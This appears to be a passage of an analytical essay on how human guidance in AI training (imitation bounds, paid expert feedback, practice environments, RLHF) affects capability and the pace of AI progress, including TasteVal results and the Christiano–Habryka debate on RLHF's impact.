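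Staying close to human behaviour sometimes reduces performance in practice. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), an earlier study by two of the same driving researchers, policies with a penalty for driving unlike humans reached their goals in 91.1 per cent of attempts among copies of themselves, compared with 93.6 per cent for policies without it. In the 2026 study, the penalty hardly changed the rate of safe arrivals but made trips longer. Cohen and colleagues also accept a limit on performance, as they expect their cautious imitator to allow "decently superhuman performance" but not the best that a machine could achieve.

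How much a bound reduces capability depends on how often people already succeed. If they succeed one time in ten and cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer over whole attempts with $q = 0.1$ could succeed every time and cause a disaster at most one time in 100,000. With the forty-choice lock, somebody who guesses at random succeeds one time in 1.1 trillion, so a bound loose enough to permit regular success would not rule out any disaster worth worrying about. A quantilizer limits the same ratio that Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi use to measure coverage. Staying close to human behaviour therefore reduces capability least on tasks where human examples already make exploration easy, and most where a learner would have to find something that people almost never do.

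## Human time and the pace of capability growth

All the human guidance in these methods takes people's time, which is harder to buy in bulk than computing power. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers to help train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) price an hour on an H100, a processor widely used for training, at $2.50. At these rates, an hour of an attorney's time costs the same as 160 hours on an H100.

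A developer can double its computing power by ordering twice as many processors, but to double its supply of legal judgement it has to find a second attorney. Legal judgement also comes slowly. People who compare short video clips supply at most about 1,200 bits of information an hour, while an attorney who needs half an hour to decide which of two contracts is better supplies at most two, at $200 each.

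### What developers buy

Much of this work goes through agencies. One of the largest is Mercor, which started in 2023 as a recruitment tool. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91 per cent came from companies that build large general-purpose models, and Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Roughly two thirds of revenue goes to the contractors, who include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates.

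*The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that by August Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $135 each. Mercor's chief executive puts its network at more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*), so well under 1 per cent of them are working on a given day. Plenty of people are willing to do the work, but probably few know the particular things that a model still gets wrong.

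Their work takes several forms, and only some of it helps a model find a solution.

| What experts produce | How a developer can use it | Does it guide the search? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers that the model sees | As text to copy, or as an opening to continue | Yes |
| Reference answers that the model doesn't see | To check the model's final answer | No |
| Grading criteria | To score each attempt | Only if they give partial credit |
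| Ratings of the model's answers | To train a reward model | Only if raters can recognise progress |
| Practice tasks | To set what the model attempts | Indirectly, through their difficulty |
| Evaluations | To measure a finished model | No |

Partial credit can let a model learn from tasks it rarely completes perfectly. Suppose a legal memo has to meet ten criteria, and the model meets each one half the time, independently of the others. If only a perfect memo earns a reward, about one attempt in 1,024 earns one. If each criterion earns a tenth of a point, almost every group of eight attempts has a range of scores, so the model can start learning immediately.

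Grading criteria that experts write in advance are a reward function, so this part of the market isn't human-in-the-loop training, although it uses a lot of human time.

Developers are also buying environments in which AI agents can practise. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, as Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Foody writes that Deeptune's staff spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which agents can practise professional tasks. People need to build such an environment only once, whereas rating answers takes human time for every answer. Some researchers therefore expect practice environments to replace part of the human feedback. Mercor maintains that experts remain irreplaceable in fields such as law, but its forecasts suggest a smaller role for paid human time. It expects its gross margin to rise from 33 per cent in the second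 quarter of 2026 to 56 per cent in 2030. Direct costs, mainly payments to contractors, would then fall from 67 to 44 cents per dollar of revenue.

### Does human guidance bring progress forward?

The argument that human decisions make capabilities arrive sooner is that learners are held back by how rarely they succeed, and human decisions make success more common.

On some tasks, such as Minecraft and StarCraft, learners are held back because they rarely succeed, but this is seldom the only obstacle. The essay *You can't skip exploration* lists three factors in research progress: how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each one, and the quality of their exploration. Human guidance mainly improves the third.

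How much human guidance speeds up development depends on how much of the total time is spent on exploration. Suppose a new capability takes 100 days to develop, half of that time is spent finding the first successes, and human guidance makes this search ten times faster. Development then takes 55 days, which is 1.8 times as fast. If the search takes up only ten of the 100 days, development still takes 91.

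There is strong evidence that human decisions make success more common, but much of the benefit can come from the first few hours of human work, as it did with the half-hour of recorded driving. Expert time therefore looks like a less serious bottleneck, though adding more of the same kind of help won't keep accelerating progress.

Whether human guidance makes capabilities arrive sooner depends on what developers would have done without it. In Go, they would have waited about one more day. In StarCraft, the program trained without human games was still far from competent when training ended. Language models may need human solutions less as they improve, because PrefixRL can use a model's own rare successes instead. Human guidance therefore saves the most time where no practical amount of computing would find a first success.

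### A head start or faster growth

A higher growth rate eventually gives a learner a larger lead than a head start does. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every year. Help that doubles the measure once puts the learner a year ahead, and the lead stays at one year. Help that raises the growth rate by 10 per cent puts the learner five weeks ahead after one year and a full year ahead after ten.

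Human examples become less useful over time, which can limit how much they speed up capability growth, even though a developer can reuse them and add to them. *Research is exploration* makes this point about research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. As a field advances, old judgements become less useful. This limits the one-time gain from absorbing every textbook and expert interview, though the essay leaves open by how much. Demonstrations also become less useful as a model improves, because it learns little from another example of something it already does well.

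If half of the useful examples go out of date each year and experts add 100,000 new ones, the number of useful ones levels off at 200,000. Increasing it further requires more experts every year, or examples that stay useful for longer.

Models can instead produce the guidance, as when an earlier version of DeepSeek's R1 wrote the reasoning samples for a later stage of its training. The gains can compound because a better model can write better examples, and computing power rather than human time limits how many it can write.

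Human help would then have mattered as a head start. If it let models start guiding their own training six months earlier, later capabilities would also arrive about six months earlier, with no further change in the growth rate. Models are unlikely to take over this guidance completely, however, because unfamiliar failures may still need a person, as they did with UniIntervene. Where no automatic check exists, a model that writes its own examples can also pass its mistakes on to its successor.

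### Models that choose experiments better than experts

In AI research, models have begun to outperform people at some of the decisions that guide a search. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on eight open-ended tasks in areas such as choosing pre-training data and fine-tuning models. In each run, a person or a model described experiments in words, and a separate model, which was the same in every run, coded and ran them. Each run was limited to 40 hours on one processor.

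Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each task. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, it would need about 17 hours of processor time to match a result that took the expert 40 hours. An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

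The models' scores at the end of a run have improved more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' results about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The recent change is therefore mainly in how quickly models reach a good result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this doesn't show that people are more inventive. Tasks this short may not require invention.

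A more serious limitation is that the tasks provide a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When the researchers withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts never attempted this harder version. The best experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Another strong model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

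Choosing which problem to work on is a separate skill. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. However, the models were scored against the researchers' preferences, so a model with better judgement than theirs would also have lost points.

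More computing can improve a model's judgement, but not an expert's. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, which increased the total cost by 53 per cent and the model's efficiency by a factor of 1.38. That gain in efficiency equals 1.4 months of progress on the current trend, though the confidence interval includes no gain.

Google DeepMind was more cautious about its own work in October 2026, the month of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company found no significant acceleration in its AI progress and attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

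If each of those changes took as much human time as before, removing people from the other 12 per cent would let the same staff make only 1.14 times as many changes. But the real saving could be much larger, because a change that a person approves in five minutes counts the same as one that takes them all day. The steady rate of progress is better evidence that AI had not yet removed the main constraints.

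At the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts are compatible if further gains are getting harder to find but AI's help has kept progress from slowing.

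TasteVal and the Google DeepMind figures are about research work, not guidance during training. A model that chooses good experiments may still be a poor source of demonstrations for a robot. The connection to training is indirect. If new methods take less human time to develop, researchers may sooner find ways to train models without human guidance.

### Did research on human feedback speed up AI?

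Human guidance can also speed up progress by making AI products easier to sell, which brings in revenue and investment to pay for larger models. This is the main criticism of research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training with a reward model based on people's judgements. Researchers who wanted to make AI systems controllable, including Paul Christiano, did much of the early work. Christiano defends this research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

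Christiano argues that researchers need basic methods to work before they can make progress on harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, rely on the same technique of learning a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive. A working system also lets researchers observe failures that they could otherwise only speculate about.

He thinks developing RLHF sped up AI progress only slightly, because training on good examples works nearly as well and others would have developed RLHF anyway. He also thinks that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what models could do, and that progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they found out. He guesses that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

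Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that RLHF was inevitable, because Anthropic was the only other leading developer that had built a system for it, and many of its staff had come from the same group of researchers. Habryka thought the method was commercially valuable because it gave developers control, letting them stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he saw as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

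Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had been easy for the public to use. He said people had been underestimating language models and would soon have found out how good they were from another product. He had seen comparisons between a version trained on examples and one trained with RLHF, and the differences were real but modest.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved far worse than ChatGPT, and one commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that training on examples was not a commercially viable substitute for RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney is weak evidence for either side because the argument rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained it.

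Habryka and Christiano ended up disagreeing less than they had at first. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of it, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected much of the extra money to go directly into building more general AI. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks by his figures.

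Since then, learning from human feedback has become a normal part of training. DeepSeek used it for R1, for example, and the company Surge AI specialises in expert preference data. This fits Christiano's view that others would have adopted the method. But they adopted it after ChatGPT had shown its value, so we can't infer how long they would have taken without that example.

Later progress in reasoning depended much less on human judgement, since R1-Zero improved with only automatic checks. That supports Christiano's claim that RLHF mainly makes models more useful and adds little to the capabilities that matter most for risk. However, RLHF also gave developers early experience in applying reinforcement learning to language models, and Christiano recalls that the first project required substantial new infrastructure. Some of that experience probably carried over to training with automatic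 checks. A saving of even one month would equal the top of Christiano's range for the whole effect of ChatGPT.
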